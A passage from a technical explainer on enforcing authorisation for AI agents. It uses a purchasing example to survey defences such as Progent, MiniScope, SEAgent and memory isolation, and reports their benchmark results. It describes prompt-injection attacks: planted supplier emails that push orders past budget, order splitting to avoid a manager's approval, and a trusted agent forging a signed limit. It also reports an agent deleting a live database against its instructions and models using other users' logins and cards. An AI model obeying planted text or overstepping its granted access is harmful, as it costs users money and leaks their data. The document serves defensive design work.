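Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested what happens when a system checks the path a delegation takes but not how much authority it passes on, in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. They used a fictional healthcare claim that passed from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its own requests, while separate evidence carried the original authority along the chain.

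The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered requests and reused approvals. In the fifteenth, the researchers expanded the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent to include approving the reimbursement. The check accepted this because it verified only that the right agents appeared in the right order. The researchers tested that check in isolation. To use the same attack against the whole system, an outsider would also have needed to obtain a secret key.

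The hospital's agent, a trusted participant, could do more. The agents shared one secret key for protecting the evidence, so this agent could alter the evidence and make it look valid again. In a separate test, the agent raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, and the altered request passed every check.

The purchasing company would have the same weakness if its agent and sub-agents shared a key that protected Ana's limit, because any of them could change €400 to €4,000. The company could prevent this by having the authorisation server sign the limit with a key that none of the agents holds, and having the ordering service check every order against the signed limit. In the experiment, the full set of checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time, so speed is unlikely to be a serious objection. However, the experiment used a fixed chain of four known agents, and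 a system that chooses its sub-agents as it runs would be harder to check.

Some tokens prevent this kind of growth by design. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons and Biscuits, tokens whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. Like Hardy's capabilities, they give authority to the program that holds them. The agent could add "search only" to its €400 token and pass it to the sub-agent without asking a central server. The ordering service would still have to be able to interpret the added restriction.

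### When every call is authorised but the total is not

Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for orders above €1,000, and Ana asks for €4,800 of glassware by Friday. The agent places five orders of €960. Ana is allowed to buy glassware, the supplier is on the approved list, the tokens are valid and each order is below the threshold. All five orders go through without the manager seeing them, although the rule was meant to require approval for a purchase of this size.

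The agent may split an order because the supplier ships from five warehouses or because small orders arrive sooner, rather than to avoid the manager.

For money, a running total is the obvious remedy. The ordering service adds up Ana's orders and asks for approval when the total passes €1,000. The company then has to decide which orders belong together:

- A total for each buyer misses a purchase that the agent splits between Ana and Ben.
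- A total for each supplier misses a purchase split between two dealers.
- A daily total misses orders spread over a week.
- A monthly total for the whole agent catches all of these within the month, but soon sends every box of gloves to the manager.

A limit on total purchases for each task would be closest to what the company wants, but someone has to decide whether beakers ordered on Tuesday belong to the same task as flasks ordered on Monday. A weekly limit for each buyer, plus a higher one for the agent across all buyers, would probably be a reasonable start.

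Sub-agents can together exceed a budget even when each stays within its own limit. Suppose Ana gives the agent a €1,000 budget, and it starts three sub-agents with €900 each. Each sub-agent has less authority than the agent that created it, so the shrinking rule holds at each handover, but together they can spend €2,700. A signed token with a fixed limit cannot prevent this, because the limit in one sub-agent's token does not fall when another sub-agent spends. The ordering service has to keep one shared budget and deduct every order from it.

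Information is much harder to limit than money because there is no obvious total to cap. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks several agents to summarise the liabilities of a company up for sale. One agent retrieves documents and another combines them. Each may be allowed to read its material without anyone having authorised the combination. The retrieving agent also has no access to a restricted memo about a possible large liability. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but not to one that appears complete. Checking each document separately would miss both problems, so the paper argues for governing the whole chain of steps.

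Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old problem in statistical databases, where several permitted queries can together reveal a protected record. Database designers can add noise to the answers or audit the queries, but these methods do not transfer well to an agent that combines contracts, emails and web pages in ordinary language. The review sets seven requirements for agent authorisation, and a limit on aggregation is the least satisfied. None of the ten families of mechanisms it compares meets this requirement more than partially, and it found no system that limits total use of information according to the original task.

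Ben can therefore still work out Ana's 12% discount by comparing past order prices with the supplier's public price list. The company can protect the discount most reliably by no longer showing Ben what it paid for laboratory orders, even though those prices reveal little by themselves.

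## How can a system block tool calls that exceed an agent's authority?

A €400 limit on Ana's glove order works only if something blocks larger orders. The company could write the limit into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or put the limit in software that every order must pass through and that the model cannot change.

Instructions are easier to write and usually work, but PocketOS's agent deleted the live database despite instructions against destructive commands. Early defences against prompt injection tried to strengthen instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after every tool result, or by putting markers around outside text and telling the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, reran several of these defences and found that they did little to stop attacks. Classifiers trained to spot planted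 instructions missed many of them and raised false alarms.

A limit enforced in software does not depend on how the model reasons. In the simplest case, which Noyan gives in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, nobody can misuse a credential that is not in the agent's context. According to AWS, a common mistake is to rely on the agent's own judgment without an independent check at the tool.

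Many software kits for building agents provide only part of such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but by default do not check whether it may make a particular call. With a kit like this, the company could decide whether its agent can place orders, but an agent allowed to do so could place an order of any size for either buyer.

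### One order through an enforcement point

For its four tools, the company could start with this policy:

| Tool call | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search the catalogue | None | Allow |
| Read email | The message is in the purchasing mailbox | Allow |
| Open a contract | It covers goods that the signed-in buyer buys | Allow |
| Send email | The recipient is an approved supplier, and the agent has not opened another supplier's contract during this task | Allow |
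| Place an order | The buyer buys these goods, the supplier is approved, and the buyer's orders this week stay within €1,000 | Allow |
| Place an order | As above, but the week's total passes €1,000 and the order is within the buyer's own limit | Ask the purchasing manager |
| Place an order | The task's total would pass the budget the buyer set | Block, whatever the other rules allow |
| Anything else | | Block |

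Suppose Ana asks an agent to spend at most €400 on gloves. The agent reads the supplier's email with the planted instruction and tries to order 400 boxes.

1. **Proposed call.** The model writes a call to the ordering tool with the product, the supplier and the quantity. The host adds Ana's identity from her signed-in session, so that no email can persuade the model to name a different buyer. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* likewise recommends passing the user's identity along with every call.
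2. **Policy lookup.** The enforcement point finds the rules on placing orders and the facts they depend on, including the catalogue price of €9 a box. It does not accept a total from the model, which could write "€360" next to a quantity of 400.
3. **Decision.** The order comes to €3,600, which is over Ana's budget, so the enforcement point blocks it.
4. **Execution.** The ordering service receives nothing. The model gets the reason for the refusal and proposes 40 boxes for €360 instead. This call passes, and the enforcement point signs in to the ordering service with a credential the model has never held.
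5. **Log.** The enforcement point records both proposals, the buyer, the rule that decided each one, and the result.

Some agent toolkits already let developers check a tool call before it runs. For example, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. A Pi extension can cancel the call and send the model the reason.

The reason given for blocking a call helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but a misled agent can also use it to find a call that would be allowed. The policy therefore applies the €400 budget to the task's total spending, so the agent cannot get around the limit by splitting the order into smaller ones.

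### Rules on tools and arguments

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, checks every call against rules about the tool and its arguments. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The company can write permanent rules itself, while a language model writes the rules for each task:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model turns the user's request into an initial policy. For Ana, this would allow glove orders up to €400.
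2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It has not yet seen the call's result, so planted text in the result cannot influence this decision.
3. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new policy with the old one.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

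A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a policy change automatically only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. If a planted email leads the model to propose a €4,000 limit, the solver finds that a €3,600 order would pass the new policy but not the old one, and Progent holds the change for approval. However, the solver does not correct an initial policy that was too generous.

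Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024 that simulates an assistant handling banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, count 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions of them with an attack. In an attack version, an email, file or other tool result contains a planted instruction, such as one to send money to the attacker. The benchmark measures how often the agent follows the planted instruction (the attack success rate) and how often it completes the user's task. The users in these tests are honest and the attacks come from outside, so a good score is no evidence that a system would stop Ben from opening Ana's contracts through the agent.

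With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many useful tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every policy update that expanded the agent's permissions, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote policies when no expansion was refused. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewer knew what to look for. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to read.

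On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think these would fool people too.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some later models resist these attacks much better. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 6.8% of the planted instructions with no defence and 0.5% with Progent.

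*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that planted text could cause the update step to relax a policy. The solver protects against the second problem only if someone rejects the relaxed policy.

Rules of this kind can't stop an attack that stays within the limits. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the listing could simply change its contents. That exclusion is reasonable for a benchmark, but a purchasing company should worry about similar attacks. A supplier has an incentive to write a product description that persuades the agent to choose its gloves, and the resulting order would break no rule.

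Progent also checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop the agent from telling Ben about Ana's discount in a chat reply. To prevent that, the company has to keep the agent from reading the discount.

### Permissions worked out from the task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions instead of having a person or model write them. It starts from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack publish, and the operations each scope allows. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers them all with the smallest total number of allowed operations.

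Suppose Ana wants the agent to read a quote and reply. The mail service offers a reading scope with 5 operations, a sending scope with 2 and a full-access scope with 20. Reading and sending together include 7 operations, fewer than the 20 in full access, so the solver selects those two scopes. Ana then approves them, and software outside the model rejects any call they don't cover.

Real services are more complicated. In Google Calendar, an agent can get access to 24 of the 37 operations through more than one route. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same job as the solver and compared their choices. Proprietary models matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. When the proprietary models differed from the solver, they usually granted too much access.

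*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it did not need. Telling such a model to be stricter would fix the second mistake but make the first worse.

People who configure real products also grant too much access. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations but needed only 32, and its permissions let it change and delete emails although ChatGPT presented it as read-only.

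The solver counts operations, so it treats reading a message and deleting one as equal unless the company changes the weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether several sets can tie for the lowest total weight. If they do, the solver chooses among them arbitrarily, even though they may allow different actions.

MiniScope also cannot stop misuse of a permission that the user has granted. Ordering 400 boxes requires the same permission as ordering 40, so the planted order would go through.

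AgenTRIM, which Betser and colleagues built, adjusts the agent's tools at each step. Before deployment, it runs the agent to find out which tools it really has and what they do. It labels tools that only read as low risk and tools that change something as high risk. During a task, the tools available depend on what the model has just proposed:

- If it proposes only low-risk tools, it can use all the low-risk tools.
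- If it proposes only high-risk tools, it can use just the ones it proposed.
- If it proposes both, it can use the low-risk ones now and has to propose the others again later.

A second language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task so far but not the agent's reasoning.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded much less often, and the agent completed more useful tasks than it did with no defence. The improvement probably comes partly from working in short steps with a running summary, because the agent completed far fewer tasks when the researchers removed the summary.

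The second model can also make mistakes, and because its summary draws on tool results, text planted in those results could reach it. The default labels also suit the purchasing agent poorly. Opening a contract only reads data, so AgenTRIM would treat it as low risk even when the agent opens Ana's contract for Ben.

PAuth, which Surapani and colleagues describe in their review, divides a request into small pieces and uses the wording to derive an exact permission for each. This would suit a specific request such as "order gloves for at most €400" better than a vague one such as "can you sort it out?", because the division can be ambiguous. A manipulated prompt could also contain a broader piece than the user intended.

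### Tools that stay hidden until the next step needs them

An enforcement point refuses a bad call after the model has proposed it. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) instead hide risky tools so that the model cannot propose calling them, a method they call risk-aware causal gating.

A developer first describes each tool by what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. For the purchasing agent, the ordering tool might need a product and a supplier, produce an order, be high-risk and require Ana's confirmation of the amount. At each step, the software plans a route from the current situation to the goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step. The ordering tool stays hidden until Ana has confirmed the amount. If the software has no way to get her confirmation, it stops and asks for help.

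The software compares possible routes with a score, and the lowest one wins:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The software scores each route as its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, then chooses the route with the lowest score. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The company chooses λ, and a higher value penalizes risk more. Suppose Ana asks whether a supplier has gloves in stock. The agent could find out in four low-risk steps, or in two steps by placing an order, which is high-risk, and reading the confirmation. The low-risk route scores 4 and the other scores 2 + 4λ, so the software chooses the low-risk route when λ is above 0.5.

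Iyer and Babu tested seven language models on their own set of 80 tasks, each with three versions of an attack. The models made the attacker's call in 25% of trials with an older filter that ignored risk, and in none with gating. The result for gating was almost certain in advance, because gating removed the tool the attack needed. The 25% also comes from the design of the test, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut that the older filter exposed.

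The protection depends on who can supply the authorisation. When the researchers let planted text forge it, attack success returned to 25%. Their benchmark also counts reading an email as authorisation to delete it, whereas a real company would want a person to confirm the deletion.

Gating does not stop the model from changing the quantity after Ana confirms an order. It also does not stop misuse of low-risk tools, or catch a dangerous tool that a developer has labelled harmless. The company would still need the rule on Ana's budget.

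### Tracking where data came from

A rule about a single call cannot account for what the agent read before making it. Two other systems use this history.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and the other only processes text, such as the emails the plan needs (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*). An instruction that a supplier plants in an email therefore cannot add an order to the plan.

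It can still change the details. Ji and colleagues asked CaMeL to let the owner's daughter into a simulated house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message, and CaMeL followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. They tested only one scenario, so the result does not show how often such attacks would succeed. But the purchasing agent would be exposed to them whenever Ana asked it to order whatever replacement the supplier recommends.

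Ji and colleagues built SEAgent around mandatory access control, in which a system enforces rules that individual programs cannot change. Each tool, database and agent has labels that describe, for example, whether its data comes from outside the company and how sensitive its actions are. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of which information has reached which agent. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

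One SEAgent rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has read unchecked text from outside. It would stop the supplier's planted order, even for a single box, but it would also stop Ana's agent from ordering anything after reading a genuine price list. The company could have SEAgent ask Ana in such cases, but if she chose to always allow orders that follow supplier emails, the next planted order could get through.

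SEAgent can also use the graph in the same way as CoSAI's "tainted" mark. It can block an email because the agent has opened a contract, however the model words the email. Like the mark, it also blocks harmless emails.

SEAgent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so this result does not show how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the same rules would have blocked.

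In one of the API-Bank tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had read Wikipedia before it tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would prevent these errors, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant an instruction there.

SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it. If the company added a payment tool and forgot to write a rule for it, SEAgent would let the agent use it freely. SEAgent also cannot catch a bad decision that its rules permit, such as an unfair choice between two approved suppliers.

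### Do strict limits make agents useless?

The company might reasonably worry that so many restrictions will make the agent fail at much of its work. Published tests give some idea of how much such restrictions reduce an agent's performance. The table omits PAuth because Surapani and colleagues describe its design but give no results.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Useful tasks completed | Cost |
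|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | About the same with and without it | Extra model calls to write and update policies |
| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten real apps | Not tested | Not tested | 1% to 6% more time |
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | Substantially fewer with it | More with it than without | About 1.85 times the time and twice the money |
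| Causal gating | Its authors' own benchmark, with seven models | 25% with an older filter, 0% with gating | All the tasks that needed a risky action, with either | About 17% more tokens than the older filter |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, as Betser and colleagues report it | Few | Very few | About three times the time or more |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for usefulness | 39.1% without it, 0% with it | 73.0% without it, 68.3% with it | About a third more tokens |

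Each row mainly shows what happened when researchers added one system to one agent. The rows do not form a ranking, because the tests used different models, attacks and tasks, and Betser and colleagues took CaMeL's results from its own paper instead of running it again.

Some limits make agents much less useful. Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps each tool in a separate compartment. On tasks that needed two tools, the share of correct tool calls fell from 79% to 37%, and IsolateGPT flagged 18% of harmless tasks as attacks. Causal gating performed poorly when Iyer and Babu set λ too low, at 0.5. The software kept choosing a short route through a tool it was not authorised to show, and half the tasks that needed a risky action failed.

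More precise limits interfere less with useful work. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that removes whole tools before the task starts. With the filter, the agent completed fewer useful tasks and more attacks got through, because the filter had to allow or remove each tool without considering how the agent would use it. The purchasing company would have the same problem if it could only switch the ordering tool on or off, whereas a rule on the amount still lets Ana get her gloves.

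The loss may be greater in everyday use, because benchmark tasks tend to be short and have clear goals, while Ana's requests are often vague and suppliers change products and prices. Still, a wrongful refusal usually does little harm. If SEAgent's loss of about five percentage points carried over to a purchasing agent with 200 tasks a month, Ana and Ben would have to finish about ten more tasks themselves each month. That extra work seems worthwhile to block a €3,600 mistake, but not for an agent that only searches the catalogue.

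### What sandboxes and network limits add

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the code inside it can reach. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) recommends running an agent's code in a sandbox, away from live systems and credentials.

Sandboxes are most useful when an agent can run commands. A rule can easily check the amount in an order, but a command may start a script that does something the command's text doesn't reveal. If the sandbox has no network connection, the script cannot send data out, whatever code it contains.

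Network limits can also stop an agent from bypassing the enforcement point. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this version cannot check tools built into the agent. The purchasing company could stop such tools from placing unchecked orders by having the ordering service accept connections only from the enforcement point.

Neither measure can judge whether a permitted email is appropriate. The email tool needs a connection to the mail server, and it uses the same connection whether the agent is asking the glassware supplier about delivery or telling it a competitor's prices. Both emails may also go to the same approved address. A rule on arguments can restrict the recipient, and flow tracking can reveal that the agent has opened the competitor's contract, but someone has to read the email to decide whether it should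 go out.

### When human approval helps

Current products ask users for approval at different points. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude asks before every call to a tool server that the user has added. OpenAI's Codex asks only before riskier actions, such as using the network. Connectors for ChatGPT and Claude ask once, when the user connects a service, and some custom agents never ask.

Asking the user to approve every tool call gives them the most chances to catch a mistake, but Zhu and colleagues share NIST's worry that constant requests will tire people until they approve calls without reading them.

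Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate the burden of confirmation prompts. MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, Ana and Ben would see 90 to 300 prompts if they made 500 requests in that time. Because the users were simulated, the study did not measure how carefully real people would read the prompts after seeing many of them.

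An "always allow" button reduces approval prompts, but it also removes the user's check on later calls. If Ana clicked it the first time the agent tried to place an order, a planted instruction could make the agent place another one months later without asking her.

Approval works best when prompts are rare and the person can see what is wrong. A prompt such as "400 boxes of gloves for €3,600; Ana's budget is €400 and her last order was 40 boxes" makes the mistake obvious to the purchasing manager, while "Allow the agent to place an order?" gives the manager little to go on. The enforcement point should generate this text from the actual call, because a misled model could describe the order as a routine restock.

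The company could also have a manager approve the whole plan before the agent starts. The manager would then see five orders of €960 as one purchase of €4,800. If the model writes the plan before it reads any outside text, a supplier's email cannot influence the plan. But the approval only limits the agent if software blocks every call outside the plan until someone approves the change.

Plans also go out of date, and *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that a system may still permit a call after the evidence behind it has become stale. If the manager approves a glassware order on Monday and the price doubles by Thursday, the approval should no longer apply. A price ceiling and an expiry date would keep the system from relying on the outdated approval.

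A change of plan can be harder for a user to judge than the original plan. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent changes its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail so the agent can send and delete messages. The user refuses, which stops both the attack and the reply. A busier user who wanted the reply might have granted full access and allowed the deletion too. If the prompt had listed sending and deleting separately, the user could have allowed the reply and refused the deletion.

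## How does agent memory leak between users, and how can it be kept separate?

Because checks on tool calls don't cover chat replies, the company also has to control which stored notes enter the model's context.

### One note, from writing to deletion

Suppose Ana tells the agent, "The glassware supplier gives me 12% off list prices. Take that off before you compare quotes." The host saves this as a note that contains a secret (her discount) and a rule that makes sense only for her supplier.

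*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a stored memory into six phases, and Ana's note could affect Ben in any of them.

| Phase | What happens to the note | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The host saves it | The host leaves out Ana's name |
| Store | A model merges it with other notes | The summary reads "Suppliers give 12% off list prices" |
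| Retrieve | Ben asks about glassware, and the host searches memory | The search returns Ana's note |
| Execute | The model reads the note and answers or acts | Ben learns the discount, or the agent applies it to his furniture |
| Share | The invoice-checking agent copies the note | Ben gets the discount from that agent instead |
| Forget | Ana deletes the note | The summary and the copy remain |

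The working rule can cost Ben money without revealing anything to him. For example, Ben wants the cheaper of two desks. One has a list price of €950, and a dealer has quoted €860 for the other. The agent takes 12% off the list price, gets €836 and orders the first desk. Ben is charged the full €950, which is €90 more than he had to pay.

### One pool of notes for everyone

A host usually searches memory by converting each note and each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then loads the few notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. The search doesn't check who each note belongs to, so if Ben asks about glassware prices, it will probably load Ana's note.

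Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, an October 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues. The study used invented users and traced leaks between them to this kind of pooled search. Three fixes each blocked the leak: dividing the store by user, filtering the search by recorded owner, and checking the owner of each search result. All three are ordinary software, so the company could apply them without a better model.

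An agent can leak a secret even if no note in its memory states it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals unpublished research. Bhattarai and Vu argue that such agents save whatever improves their performance and cannot tell what is safe to share.

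### Contamination without an attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent wrongly applies what it saved from one user to another. In the paper's example, a hospital user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. Later, another user asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, and gets the 12-month figure with no sign that anything is wrong.

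The tests covered two agents, both running GPT-4o. One writes code to query hospital databases and stores past questions with their solutions. The other works in a Slack workspace and keeps the full history of everyone's conversations in its context.

The researchers wrote harmless conventions like the one about "last year" and had one user state each of them. They then gave a different user up to three related tasks, all of which the agent could complete correctly without the convention. They ran each combination three times and counted how often the earlier conversation changed the result.

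| What the convention changes | Purchasing example | MIMIC-III hospital data | eICU hospital data | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term | "Urgent" means by Friday | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| How to process figures | Take 12% off list prices | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| The steps to follow | Skip comparison quotes | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All conventions | | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

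The rates are high partly because the researchers picked tasks that each convention was likely to spoil. They show what tends to happen when a misleading note comes up, not how often one comes up in an ordinary office.

Yang and colleagues also tried cleaning each conversation before the agent saved it. A language model rewrote the record to keep facts and useful steps but remove personal preferences, local definitions and formatting rules. If the model couldn't separate them, the agent saved nothing. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% in Slack but only from 71% to 33% on the eICU hospital data. The eICU agent's memory includes program code, where a convention can remain after the model has removed it from the surrounding text.

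Cleaning would also remove Ana's rule about the 12% from the shared notes. That protects Ben, but Ana still needs the rule, so the company would have to keep a private copy for her.

### Acting with another person's credentials

Memory can also hold logins that let an agent act as someone else. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, by putting 763 of the users' past logins into one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, a search for the five most relevant notes returned another user's login. Across 54 configurations of the notes and the search, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only dividing the memory by user reduced it to zero.

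The agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek's model used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes were written as records of earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user.

So and colleagues then tested a deliberately risky case, in which they replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's working login and presented it as the current user's record. Seven models each used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs. When they restored the user's own login alongside the wrong one, use of the wrong account fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek's model and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5.

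The wording of the note mattered a great deal:

- **Naming the owner within the sentence**, as in "Earlier session for Norman: logged into…", nearly eliminated misuse. Compared with otherwise identical notes that named nobody, it fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs.
- **Adding the owner in brackets at the end** worked for some models only. Grok 4.7 stopped misusing the login completely, but Claude Sonnet 5 still did so in 28 of 35 runs.
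- **Naming the wrong owner** brought much of the misuse back.

The last result means the owner's name has to come from a reliable source, such as the buyer's signed-in session, and not from the model's inference about who was speaking. When memory contained only the user's own logins, naming the owner led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks.

So and colleagues chose their main hypothesis after collecting most of the data, and they label the finding exploratory. However, the effect was large and reappeared in later tests they had specified in advance.

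They express the risk as a product:

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(used | exposed) × P(changed | used)

Suppose another buyer's details reach the agent's context in 80% of tasks, the agent uses them in 5% of those cases, and 20% of those uses change the other buyer's account. Harm then occurs in 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.8% of tasks. A test that counted only exposure would give a rate of 80%, a hundred times the rate of harm.

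For secrets, though, exposure is much closer to the harm itself. The agent can reveal Ana's discount to Ben just by mentioning the figure, without logging in to anything. Even with credentials, the formula leaves out some damage. When the models misused a Gmail login, they mostly read the other person's mail, which changed nothing in the account.

Success rates can hide the problem too. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's account. In one of those runs, it bought the requested earbuds with that user's saved card.

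The host should store passwords, not the agent's memory, but the agent can reasonably remember supplier account numbers, delivery addresses and budget codes. If Ben orders from a dealer that Ana also uses and the agent finds only her account number, it may charge his order to her department.

### Notes that gain authority when a model summarises them

Agents summarise old conversations to save space, and a summary can sound more certain than its source. Lin and colleagues describe a test, PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers question the agent in a new one. In their saved notes, the agents sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

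Summarizing a conversation can make an opinion look like permission. Suppose Ben says, "I think my manager's fine with skipping quotes on small orders." A summary may shorten that to "Small orders do not need comparison quotes." Three months later it reads like company policy, and nothing in it shows Ana or the model that it began as Ben's guess about his manager.

Louck identifies two other ways in which text can gain authority. A trusted tool may repeat it, or several notes derived from one source may appear to confirm one another. Louck proposes tying authority to an authenticated origin or an explicit endorsement, so that rewording a note can't increase what it permits. Ben's remark would carry only Ben's authority, even if a summary made it sound official. Louck checked the rule with formal methods, but it works only if the software labels origins correctly.

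Filtering a summary after it is written may not remove the influence of harmful text in the original discussion. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Summaries of the hostile discussions usually passed a standard toxicity check, yet agents that read them wrote more hostile replies than their counterparts in the constructive discussions. Removing the hostile text before summarising greatly reduced the effect, while cleaning the finished summary could leave it in place. The experiment tested tone, not authority, but false permissions could plausibly persist in the same way, because a summary tends to omit the details that would show they were false.

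Summarising a record can also leave the result without an owner. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports this bug in a memory system that extracted facts from longer records. When a user called Alice wrote that she was meeting someone at 3pm, the system saved the extracted fact with the owner field blank. It treated facts with no owner as "system memory", which everyone could read. The developers found the bug before it affected outside users and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original record.

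### Where to separate the notes

The company can protect Ana's note at several points, and each design stops a different set of failures.

| Design | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each buyer | Any search of Ben's notes that returns Ana's | The host opens the wrong store, or Ana needs to share something |
| One store, filtered by owner during the search | The same, if every way of reading memory uses the filter | A developer forgets the filter in one place |
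| An ownership check on the text a search returns | Mistakes in the search filter | The owner label is wrong or missing |
| Authorisation of everyone in the conversation before text enters the context | Leaks in group chats as well as private ones | The list of participants is wrong |
| Records of origin that survive summarising | Lost owners and false authority | Nothing acts on the records |

Separate stores are the simplest to reason about. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the Model Context Protocol ecosystem, cites Amazon's advice to use separate indexes or filters for each tenant. It also describes a leak through shared caches, which neither measure would stop. Servers that run language models often save their work on a prompt and reuse it for others that begin the same way, and researchers have shown that one customer can use this shared cache to learn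 about another's prompts. The company would have to ask its model provider how it separates these caches.

A filter protects only the searches that apply it. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) tested a product called AgentMemory, which failed to keep users' memories apart. A later bug report found that one of its shared search functions did not filter by agent. This is a good reason to both filter searches and check who owns the results, even though either should be enough alone.

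The check shouldn't replace the filter, because it removes notes only after they have taken up places in the search results. In So and colleagues' shared store, the search returned only other users' logins for 79.5% of the required apps. A check would have discarded them all and left the agent without the user's own login, which a filtered search could have found.

### Authorisation before text enters the context

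Labeling each note with the user it came from isn't enough to determine what the agent may say in a group. Suppose Ana told the agent about her discount in private but mentioned in a chat with Ben that the glassware supplier delivers late. Both notes came from Ana, so a system that uses only this label would treat them alike. It would either hide the late deliveries from Ben or allow the discount to appear when Ana uses the agent in front of him.

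Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, labels each note with everyone who was present when the agent recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(m) is the audience of note m, the note may enter the context only when

V ⊆ Aud(m)

In other words, everyone now present must also have been present then, or the note must be public. The rule gives these results for the purchasing agent:

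| Who is in the conversation | Discount (Ana only) | Late deliveries (Ana and Ben) | Purchasing policy (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
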